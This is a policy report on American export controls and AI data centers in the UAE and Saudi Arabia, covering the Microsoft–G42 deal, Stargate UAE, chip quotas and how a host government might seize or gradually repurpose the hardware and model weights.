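# US-controlled AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

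## The chips, the companies and what a takeover would mean

Since 2024 the United States has allowed exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, on terms meant to keep the chips under the control of American companies or subject to American rules. Gulf state money pays for much of the construction of the data centers that house them. American firms supply the hardware and run some of the sites, while companies close to the two governments run others. Both countries are long-standing security partners of the United States but also have close commercial ties with China. Supporters say the arrangements could bind two rich and ambitious states to American technology, while critics say they move vital infrastructure to governments whose interests only partly match Washington's. Much of the dispute is about how much control an American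 operator, or the US government, would keep if a host government wanted the machines for itself.

### Chips, campuses and model weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The industry often calls these chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because they were first designed for graphics. Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market, sold the H100 as its main AI chip in 2023 and followed it with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the GB300. Data center operators connect thousands of these chips so that they work as one machine.

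Electricity limits how many chips a site can hold, so developers state the size of a campus in watts. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, put the campus's eventual capacity at up to 2.5 million B200 chips. That is two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. The world's largest AI cluster at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips.

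A data center may also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes them as the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence. Because weights are a file, someone who copies them can run the model on machines in another country, and the owner cannot get the copy back. Chips, by contrast, are heavy and countable, they need a great deal of power, and each can be in only one place. A government that took over a data center but got no readable weights could still use the chips to train its own models or run any open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published). If it also got the weights of a leading closed model, it could keep using that model even after losing the building.

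### The companies

The central company in the UAE is G42. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) calls it the holding company through which Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, runs most of its AI ventures. Khazna is G42's data center subsidiary, and Core42 is its cloud computing arm. MGX is a mostly state-owned Abu Dhabi investment fund that has invested in the American AI developers OpenAI and xAI. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats G42 as effectively under the UAE's control. If the UAE government wanted to take over the machines in G42's data centers, it would therefore not first have to overcome the company's resistance.

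Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which launched in May 2025. According to Chavez, it belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Powers names xAI as a co-founder, but Chavez's account of the ownership doesn't support that.

On the American side, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design the chips. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle are cloud companies, which run data centers and rent out computing power. OpenAI and xAI are AI labs, which build models and need somewhere to run them. One site can involve several of these firms in different roles. The owner holds title to the chips or the building, the operator runs the machines day to day, and the tenant rents computing power.

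### How American export control reaches a chip abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods need a licence for which destination and user. A licence can be required for a shipment out of the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country.

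Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so many never pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips through the "foreign direct product" rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the Export Administration Regulations when its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rule for advanced chips, which had covered shipments to China and Macau, to many more destinations, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, because BIS expected Chinese firms to set up cloud servers in third countries and train models on them.

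US export law still applies to a chip after it is installed in a data center in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE government seized the chip and used it in the same data center, the seizure would most likely count as an unlicensed in-country transfer. The US could respond with fines, prosecutions, blacklists and refusals of future licences, but these penalties fall on people and companies and would not stop the chip from running.

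### Licences for the Gulf, from 2023 to May 2025

Washington first imposed the licence requirement for the Gulf by letter. In late August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that Washington had restricted sales of its A100 and H100 chips to some countries in the Middle East, and Inquirer Business' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD* (2023) reported that AMD had received a similar letter. Al-Monitor's *US denies it had blocked AI chip sales some Middle Eastern countries* (2023) reported the Commerce Department's response that it "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". Both accounts could be true, because a licence requirement lets the government approve or refuse each sale.

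In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the letters into a general rule, in force from 17 November. The rule applied to countries that raise national security concerns, countries that raise missile proliferation concerns, and countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new requirement included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam. BIS cited diversion to China and Macau as the reason for the wider list. Diversion means moving chips, or access to them, to a user the United States has not approved. Officials were to presume approval for destinations outside Macau and the embargoed countries, unless the buyer had a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. In that case, they were to presume denial.

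Licences were slow to arrive even with that presumption. Winter-Levy recounts that G42 negotiated for months and, in exchange for Nvidia chips, sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Washington had used its power over shipments to change how a foreign company behaved. But the process frustrated most of those involved, and officials wanted one they could apply in bulk.

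The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept nearly free access to chips, and embargoed countries stayed shut out. The UAE and Saudi Arabia fell into the large middle tier, which capped each country's chip imports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", the BIS measure of computing power, for 2025 to 2027. That equals roughly 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, or fewer of any faster chip. A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington.

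Companies could get around the ceiling in two ways. A company such as G42 could apply for "validated end user" status, make commitments on physical security, cybersecurity and human rights, and receive a separate, larger allowance. An American cloud company could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world. Under the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it had to keep at least half its controlled chips in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, and it could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. The rule put separate controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. According to Winter-Levy, no model had reached that threshold at the time.

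The 7 percent limit is the part of the scheme most relevant to a takeover. It restricted how much of their hardware American operators could place within reach of any one host government, even though Washington already trusted those operators.

None of this took effect. Companies were due to begin complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May, the day President Trump landed in Riyadh at the start of a Gulf tour, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It promised to issue a replacement later and told enforcement staff to ignore the old rule in the meantime (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Within days, press reports put the UAE's prospective allowance at 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the basic ceiling would have permitted over three years. The 2023 licence requirement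 stayed in force, so large Gulf shipments still needed individual approval. In July 2026, a new rule lifted that requirement for the UAE government and a list of named companies.

### Five kinds of power over a data center

People may mean different things when they call a data center "US-controlled", because control involves at least five separate powers that different parties can hold.

The first is title, or legal ownership. Chavez finds that in most of the Gulf deals a local partner owns the physical infrastructure, not counting the chips and other computing equipment. Title decides who may sell or mortgage the assets and who can claim compensation for their loss. It gives little protection against the host state, whose courts and legislature define what ownership means there. Who holds title still matters, however. Just Security highlights the possibility that G42 could own the whole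 Abu Dhabi cluster while American companies held only an exclusive right to rent their portions. A government that wanted the chips would then have to break a contract but would not have to confiscate foreign property.

Whoever runs a data center day to day decides which jobs run, who gets an account and what the logs record. Two Saudi projects announced in the same month of 2025 assign this control differently. AWS is to run the cloud systems in an "AI Zone" it is building with Humain, while Humain alone is to run a separate set of Nvidia-equipped sites. An American operator's staff can refuse an improper request and report it. They also have know-how that a host country would need, although that advantage shrinks as local companies train their own staff.

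An American company can supply a data center's fence and locked cages, but the host state controls the police and army outside, and usually the power grid and water supply too. No private operator can hold a building against a state. Chavez warns that without clear legal arrangements, "host nation sovereignty over physical assets may ultimately override U.S. influence".

Cryptographic keys are secret numbers that unlock encrypted data or prove that a command comes from someone authorized to give it. If the operator keeps the keys to a model's encrypted weights outside the country, soldiers who seize the storage drives cannot read the weights. Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because they have to be in usable form somewhere inside the machine. Keys offer less protection for the chips, because anyone who has an ordinary server can wipe it and install new software unless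 the chip itself contains a lock that someone else controls.

The last of the five is the future supply of spare parts, software updates and, above all, next-generation chips. Washington and the chipmakers control this supply and can cut it off from outside the Gulf. Just Security notes that the United States could withdraw or limit export licences if it thought a Gulf state had broken its terms, and that bargaining power on both sides will shift over the several years of the deals. A host still waiting for most of its chips has much to lose from a cut-off, but less once a few hundred thousand have arrived, at least until those chips age. Chavez describes withdrawing a licence as financially costly and politically damaging, and as a step that comes only after the harm is done.

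### Three forms of takeover

In this report, a takeover means any act, with or without soldiers, that gives the host state use of the hardware against the will of the operator or the US government.

In an open seizure, the government would nationalise the site or send in troops, and the American staff would leave or work under guard. According to Just Security, Gulf states might "try to seize control of the chips" if AI became so strategically important that they felt they had to. Everyone would know within hours. Washington could cut off supply at once, and an operator with any warning could erase model weights and destroy keys. The host would lose more this way than by any other route, so open seizure makes sense only if the machines already in the country are worth more than everything it would forfeit.

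The second form is a legal order to the operator or its local staff. A court, ministry or security service instructs the company to hand over data, give priority to a government user or open an account, and may forbid it to tell anyone. The order can go to the American parent's local subsidiary, or to an engineer who lives in the country and depends on it for a residence permit. American firms in the Gulf already have to meet both Washington's security requirements and the host's demands for sovereignty, and such an order would put the two in direct conflict. Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", which are data centers, or parts of them, where the host agrees that foreign law governs the data. When the 2025 deals were announced, it was unknown whether American officials had adopted the idea. A data embassy would give a company lawful grounds to refuse an order, but the protection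 would depend on the host keeping its promise.

Gradual unapproved use happens without any single act of seizure. Chavez calls a closely related process "drift". In Chavez's example, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips for a national AI project, then adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each step looks minor and compliant, and none triggers a new review, but no American official ever assessed the site that results. Chavez's example is about size, but use can drift in the same way, as a ministry's share of the machines grows or a project approved for hospitals begins to serve an intelligence agency. Americans may have little chance of noticing if a local company operates the site. The host risks least with this form of takeover, because no single event is serious enough for Washington to justify cutting off a partner.

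### Why the published terms point elsewhere

The publicly known security terms deal mostly with China. In October 2025, Chavez expected the Gulf licences to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel and to require logging, audits and American inspection rights. When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the Diffusion Rule, it issued three pieces of guidance in its place, on the risks of using Chinese chips, the use of American chips to train or run Chinese models, and diversion through supply chains. This focus reflects the original reason for requiring Gulf licences, which was fear of diversion.

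American analysts also worried about what the UAE and Saudi Arabia themselves could do with the chips. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recommended keeping cap-like limits on both countries because they might be able to overtake the United States in AI. A cap addresses that worry directly, whoever operates the data centers, but the Diffusion Rule's caps never came into force.

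Measures against diversion are meant to catch a smuggler, or a Chinese customer behind a shell company, by finding missing chips or suspicious tenants. They assume that the host government is helping, or at least not standing in the way. In a takeover, the host government is the opponent. The chips stay where they are, so an inspector would count the full number and a location check would raise no alarm. The inspector would also need a visa from the host government. Some of the same tools could still help against a gradual takeover, because usage logs would show a ministry's share of the machines rising. This would work only if someone beyond the host's reach receives the logs and has the authority to act on them.

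## The Microsoft and G42 agreement of 2024

The first large arrangement in the Gulf relied on an American company, Microsoft, to hold a local one, G42, to its promises. On 15 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies had also signed a security and compliance contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, after consulting the US and UAE governments.

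### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

In January 2024, the House Select Committee on the CCP found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in state surveillance and military research, according to its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024). According to Quartz, the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, named Huawei and the Beijing Genomics Institute among G42's connections. He also alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies developing technology with civilian and military uses.

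By then G42 had begun to shift from China towards the United States. The fullest account is *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written by four researchers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, after they visited the UAE in October 2024. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs and its embassy helped arrange meetings, but the government had no say in the text. A senior G42 representative told the researchers that in November 2023 the company had sold its holdings in three Chinese technology firms, ByteDance, xFusion and Honor. In December 2023 Xiao told the *Financial Times* that G42 could not work with both sides.

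G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its data centers. One G42 representative valued the scrapped hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another conceded that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that their staff had visited G42 sites and seen Huawei equipment being removed. This evidence all comes from interested parties, but it is better than the evidence that G42 sold its Chinese shares. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that those holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees Lunate and also chairs G42. CSIS judged the transfer closer to a reorganisation than a divestment.

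The undertaking applied only to G42, so other Emirati companies remained free to deal with China. The state-owned telecoms group e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 that also covered its data centers. As of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE.

The removal of Huawei was the main attraction for Washington. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" for that reason. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Pentagon officials were less sure the break would be complete.

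### What is known of the terms

The companies did not publish the assurance agreement. In a November 2025 statement, Microsoft said it covers digital and physical security, compliance with export rules, limits on technology transfer, data handling, responsible AI, and "know your customer" checks. Microsoft said both companies must meet or exceed American standards in each area. More specific details of the terms come from interviews with executives, journalists' unnamed sources, and G42 documents that the CSIS researchers saw.

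"Know your customer" is a banking term for establishing who a client is before serving them. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would have to determine who was using Microsoft's technology and refuse to let Chinese firms train AI models with it (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, reprinted by Free Malaysia Today, 2024). American regulators had proposed a similar rule for cloud companies but had not yet enacted it. According to the documents G42 showed CSIS, customers training the most advanced models would receive particular attention.

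Axios' *Scoop* (2024) gives a more exact list of restrictions, citing two people familiar with the deal, but the list concerns the export licence for one Microsoft-operated site, which is separate from the agreement. Microsoft had to keep out anyone on the BIS Entity List of restricted companies and people, as well as personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The ban also covered people in China, the Chinese government and employees of any organisation with headquarters there. Nobody could use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. The UAE is not under such an embargo, so these conditions would not have stopped its government from using the machines.

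Only one reported set of terms concerns the host state's conduct. CSIS, citing the news site Semafor, reports that the deal forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. If the report is right, Microsoft could object under the contract to some forms of gradual takeover. Much would depend on how the contract defines surveillance and whether "other" militaries include the UAE's own.

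The protection of model weights was the least settled part of the agreement. In May 2024 Smith described exporting weights as a possible second phase, with no firm date, and said the companies still had to work out how to protect them. Encryption can protect weights in storage, but at the time no method kept them encrypted while the model was running. Smith estimated that promising technical approaches were at least a year away. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault", Smith's term for a physically separate part of the data center that would hold the chips and weights and have restricted entry. This would hinder a thief or a bribed technician much more than a government that could use police to force entry.

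Microsoft said that by November 2025 it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and its own laboratories, so the weights of some closed models are probably already in the country. Microsoft did not explain in that statement how it guards them.

Most of the detail on security and audits concerns G42's data centers in general. Albergotti (2024) reported in Semafor, citing unnamed sources, that G42 had hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defences and look for gaps. The data centers physically separate the computers from cameras and cooling equipment, and Chinese nationals may not work there. G42 also monitors computing loads for signs that a customer is training a very large model. The article calls the encryption "military-level", but civilian US agencies also use the standard it names, FIPS 140-2.

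The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 told them it had adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government catalogue, SP 800-53. It also listed its duties under American export licences, including inspections, record keeping and reporting violations to BIS. The researchers found the claims plausible but could not fully verify them, and many of the measures seemed to them to be ordinary practice at commercial data centers. Such measures are meant to stop criminals and careless staff, and CSIS doubted that they would be enough against a state such as China. As an attacker, the UAE would have advantages that China lacks, including legal authority over the site and influence over the company that built it.

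### Who could enforce the promises

Despite its title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft described it in 2025 as a binding framework "between two private companies". Each company gives security assurances to its home government, but in May 2024 the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on the transfer of sensitive technology, according to the Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. The two governments concluded a general agreement on AI cooperation that September, when the UAE's president visited Washington, but neither became a party to the companies' contract.

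Microsoft is therefore the party that can enforce G42's promises. Its executives told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, where a private tribunal would issue a ruling that both companies had agreed in advance to accept. Most countries' courts will enforce such a ruling under the 1958 New York Convention, so Microsoft could expect to seize G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati judges. The threat has some force because G42 does business abroad, including AI training in California and Texas.

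That remedy suits an ordinary breach, such as G42 skipping a customer check to win business, better than a takeover by the UAE government. A London tribunal could order G42 to pay, but it would normally have no authority over the government, which did not sign the contract. Courts generally treat a company as legally separate from the state that controls it, and they protect much state property from seizure. G42 might also argue that it had obeyed a government order. Commercial contracts often excuse a party when a government act prevents it from performing, but it is not publicly known whether this one does. Even if Microsoft won, it would receive money and the chips would stay where they were. The size of the penalties is not public either, and a government that wanted the hardware badly enough could accept them.

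Microsoft might also hesitate to bring a case because it would be acting against a company it partly owns, in a country where it plans to spend billions more. It might not consider a quiet increase in a ministry's use of the machines worth a dispute.

The US government exercises its power through export licences, and the duties under them fall first on Microsoft, which would be the victim of a seizure. Washington had a looser role in approving the agreement itself. Smith called the approval provisions "informal" and said it was clear whether Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, approved of something.

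None of the known terms binds the UAE as a sovereign. The Emirati government took part in consultations and received assurances from the companies, but there is no public record that it promised not to interfere with the machines, to waive its immunity or to let foreign law govern the sites. Under a plan that Microsoft and G42 announced for Kenya in May 2024, the Kenyan government was to help set up a "trusted data zone", similar to a data embassy, in which other countries' laws could govern their data even while it was stored in Kenya. In the UAE, by contrast, the partners have emphasised Emirati law and Emirati control of data.

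### Microsoft's licences and chip numbers

Microsoft needed BIS licences for its own data centers in the UAE, regardless of what G42 had promised. Axios reported in December 2024 that officials had approved a licence in September 2024. Albergotti had reported earlier that the United States had approved a sale of Nvidia chips, including H100s, to G42 itself. The two accounts may describe the same approval or different ones. CSIS follows Axios's account, in which Microsoft operates the site.

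Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate computing power equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025, as newer GB300s. The total is 81,900 A100-equivalents, almost four times the earlier figure. Smith said at the time that the new chips would arrive "in a matter of months", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment*.

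Those numbers measure computing power, but several news reports mistook them for a count of chips. Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press report of "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported 60,400 GB300 units. The A100 dates from 2020 and scores a little under a third as much as an H100 on the BIS measure of processing performance. On that measure, the September 2025 licences cover the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s, or a smaller number of GB300s, which are faster. All of Microsoft's licences together cover the equivalent of roughly 26,000 H100s, about half of what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE as a country over three years.

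Microsoft planned more computing capacity in the UAE than its licences covered. In late 2024, Microsoft and G42 executives told CSIS that G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100 megawatts, with room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. Smith told Semafor (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, 2025) that by November 2025 Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the country before the licences came through. G42 was then still waiting for its own licence.

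Microsoft put its total spending in the UAE at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029. Just over $7.3 billion of that was for the period before the end of 2025, including the stake in G42 and more than $4.6 billion for data centers and their equipment. The 2026 war with Iran did not change the plan. In September 2026 the company said it would spend more than $10 billion by 2030 across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Most of that was not new money, since it includes the $7.9 billion already announced for the UAE, according to TMTPost's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*, a Chinese news brief. By then Washington had loosened its export controls on the UAE, as Freifeld (2026) reported in July in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

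### An experienced operator and a state-linked partner

Supporters of the model can point to Microsoft's record of running data centers around the world and to how much it stands to lose from a serious breach. It needs BIS licences for other countries too, and its staff in the UAE could notice if something changed. They numbered almost 1,000 by late 2025, counting contractors and other related staff. Some of the promises were specific enough to check, for example by looking for Huawei servers in the racks or for accounts held by customers with Chinese parent companies.

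Microsoft's executives also argued that the deal would keep the UAE on American technology, because switching would be expensive for a country that builds its public services on Azure. The CSIS researchers were sceptical. G42 was already the largest customer of Cerebras, a rival American chip designer, and its cloud arm, Core42, wanted to write software that would hide from customers which chips they were using. Engineers who can write such software are also better able to keep a data center running after an American operator leaves.

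Critics objected first to the secrecy. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing on the agreement. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted an official intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead. Microsoft later said it had consulted members of both parties and changed the agreement in response to their suggestions. The changes may well have improved the agreement, but outsiders still cannot tell which uses it forbids or how large the penalties are.

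The choice of partner is the more serious problem for anyone worried about a takeover. The agreement relies on G42 to check customers and report trouble, and G42's chairman is the host state's national security adviser. According to CSIS, DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm that *Wired* linked to hacking and mass surveillance of journalists and dissidents, dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. Enforcing a rule against surveillance would therefore depend partly on a company that may have taken on people who once carried it out. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that the July 2026 rule is meant to address G42's status by giving it nine months to become American.

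Cost also discourages strict compliance. A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that the controls were driving customers to cheaper competitors, and asked that Washington impose the same rules worldwide. The researchers concluded that the United States could support Microsoft's projects in the UAE while staying wary of the country's larger ambitions. That judgement is reasonable for a few tens of thousands of chips with an American operator, but it applies less easily to sites that are many times larger or that G42 runs itself.

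### Who owns, runs, guards and supplies the sites

Khazna builds the data centers and most likely owns the buildings, because its business is developing and leasing data centers. Microsoft appears to own the chips, since it holds the export licences and counts data center equipment in its capital spending. The chips are worth far more than the buildings. Khazna expected construction of the 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman to cost $272 million, while CSIS's estimates of chip costs imply that the processors to fill it would cost $2 billion or more.

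Microsoft operates the machines through Azure, and its customers include the host state. Varghese reported in *Abu Dhabi in landmark AI-cloud partnership with Microsoft, G42* that the Abu Dhabi government signed a multi-year contract with Microsoft and Core42 for its own cloud system. Core42's software encrypts data on this kind of "sovereign" cloud so that foreign governments, including the United States, cannot read data they obtain under their own laws. Microsoft could presumably still see how much computing power the Abu Dhabi government uses, but it might have trouble finding out what the government uses it for.

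There is no public information on how Microsoft, G42 and Khazna divide responsibility for security inside the fence. Outside it, the police and armed forces belong to the UAE. The UAE also provides the electricity, Nvidia supplies the chips under US export rules, and Microsoft supplies the cloud software.

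## The UAE-US campus in Abu Dhabi and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the United States announced a data center campus there. Its planned capacity is about thirty times the combined 160 megawatts of the three data centers that Khazna was building for Microsoft. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Microsoft appears to own the chips at its sites, but G42 probably owns those at Stargate UAE.

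### The framework of May 2025

The main official record of the deal is a pair of press releases. According to the longer one, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build a 5-gigawatt campus on 10 square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. The department described the campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", which does not rule out G42 as an operator too. It said the computing power was for American "hyperscalers", the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, and for approved cloud providers. It also said the two governments would strengthen the checks on who may rent the machines.

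The other release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The governments promised that the first gigawatt would meet "robust US security standards", but they did not list the standards. They gave themselves 30 days to set up a working group to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. They also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The text does not mention who will own the chips or what the UAE government may do with machines on its territory.

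Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said more definitely that American companies would run the data centers. In a post on X quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*, he wrote that Washington would authorize such a data center only if it worked with operators and cloud companies approved by the US government, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS. This condition restricts who can run a site but not who can own it. A source also told the newspaper that "approved UAE entities" would get the chips they needed, so Emirati companies could qualify as buyers.

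In October 2025, Maccioni reported for Reuters that the two sides had still not finalised the announced deal, because of security concerns about the UAE's ties to China.

### The chip quota and the capacity of the campus

Neither government published a chip quota, so the usual figure comes from press and analysts' reports. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the quota at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them and American companies 400,000.

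Accounts differ on whether the quota was guaranteed. Patel and colleagues said it was, while *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) described a framework that allowed imports of "up to" 500,000 chips. If that number is only a ceiling, the United States could approve far fewer without breaking its commitment. G42's share was also in doubt for a time. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) cites a July 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that American officials were discussing whether to cut off G42's direct access to its fifth of the chips.

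Lennart Heim of the RAND think tank also gave the estimate of 2.5 million B200 chips for the whole campus. It is the campus's 5 million kilowatts divided by 2 kilowatts per chip, about twice what a B200 itself draws. At 500,000 chips a year, filling the campus would take five years.

A separate estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce leads to nearly the same result. It put the consumption of a server with 72 GB300 chips at about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per chip, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, and the campus's 5 gigawatts could power almost 2.6 million chips, before accounting for cooling. If cooling and other losses took a fifth of the electricity, the campus could power about 2.1 million.

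The number of chips will change with later generations, because each new chip tends to use more power and do more computing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research institute's directory of large data centers, projects that the first 200 megawatts will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s. It projects that the full gigawatt, with five times the electricity, will have about eight times the computing power, equal to about 2 million H100s.

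### Who builds, owns and operates Stargate UAE

Stargate is a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build AI data centers in the United States. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI presented the Abu Dhabi cluster as the venture's first site abroad, developed in close coordination with the US government. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites.

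Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is the developer, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). IEEE ComSoc reported that G42 is paying for the construction, so Khazna or another part of G42 most likely owns the buildings.

Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but says Oracle might buy some of the chips. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (November 2025) reported that G42 would buy about 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for the first phase of the campus. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress about clusters "used and owned by G42", as quoted in The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). However, he may have meant G42's own cloud.

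At 1.94 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use 68 megawatts, about a third of the first phase's 200 megawatts. Nvidia puts two graphics processors in each GB300 module, so if 35,000 is the number of modules, they would use about two thirds. In either case, G42 would need further deliveries to fill the first phase, or a partner would have to bring its own chips.

OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a page on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. How the two companies will divide the work is not public. Patel and colleagues describe Khazna as a "colocation" business, meaning it provides the building, power and cooling while its customers run the computers. If Stargate UAE follows that pattern, Khazna's technicians will maintain the electrical and cooling equipment, Oracle will probably run the servers,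 and OpenAI will run its models on them. Emirati employees would then work inside the building every day, even though American companies operate the machines.

The other partners have narrower roles. Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems. IEEE ComSoc reported that Cisco signed a memorandum of understanding, usually a statement of intent, to provide networking, security and monitoring tools. Cisco's security products follow the "zero-trust" approach, in which the network checks every user and device at each request, including those already inside. This hinders intruders and dishonest employees, but whoever administers the system decides whom it admits. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* calls SoftBank a "strategic partner", but SoftBank has no published operating role.

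The partners want the cluster to answer requests from users in the region with little delay, so OpenAI will also need usable copies of its model weights in Abu Dhabi, and these are easier to move than chips. Patel and colleagues note that an advanced model's weights fit into a few terabytes, and they recommend that operators limit and monitor every channel through which the weights could leave.

### Land, buildings and free-zone companies

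Foreign companies often cannot buy the land under a Gulf data center. Hajjaji, a lawyer at the American firm Covington & Burling, explains that some areas bar owners from outside the Gulf and that the UAE may restrict full foreign ownership of companies in certain sectors. Most developers therefore take a long-term right to use the land. A *musataha* lets its holder build on someone else's land and own the building for a fixed term. A *usufruct* lets its holder use someone else's property and keep the income from it. Investors need to register these rights properly, especially if they want to use them as security for a bank loan.

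A foreign investor can also work through a company in a free zone, a district with its own business rules. Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai International Financial Centre both allow full foreign ownership, follow English common law and have their own courts. An American company in a dispute with its landlord could argue its case there under familiar rules. The zones offer much less protection against the state, because they exist under Emirati legislation and federal criminal law still applies inside them. Registering a holding company in a zone also doesn't bring a data center built elsewhere into the zone.

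State-backed partners may have a right of consent over important operating decisions, and Hajjaji advises investors to seek a waiver of sovereign immunity, the rule that shields a state from lawsuits and from seizure of its property. Local law may not fully recognise compensation that the parties fixed in advance, so a contract with a large penalty for expelling the operator could be worth less than it appears.

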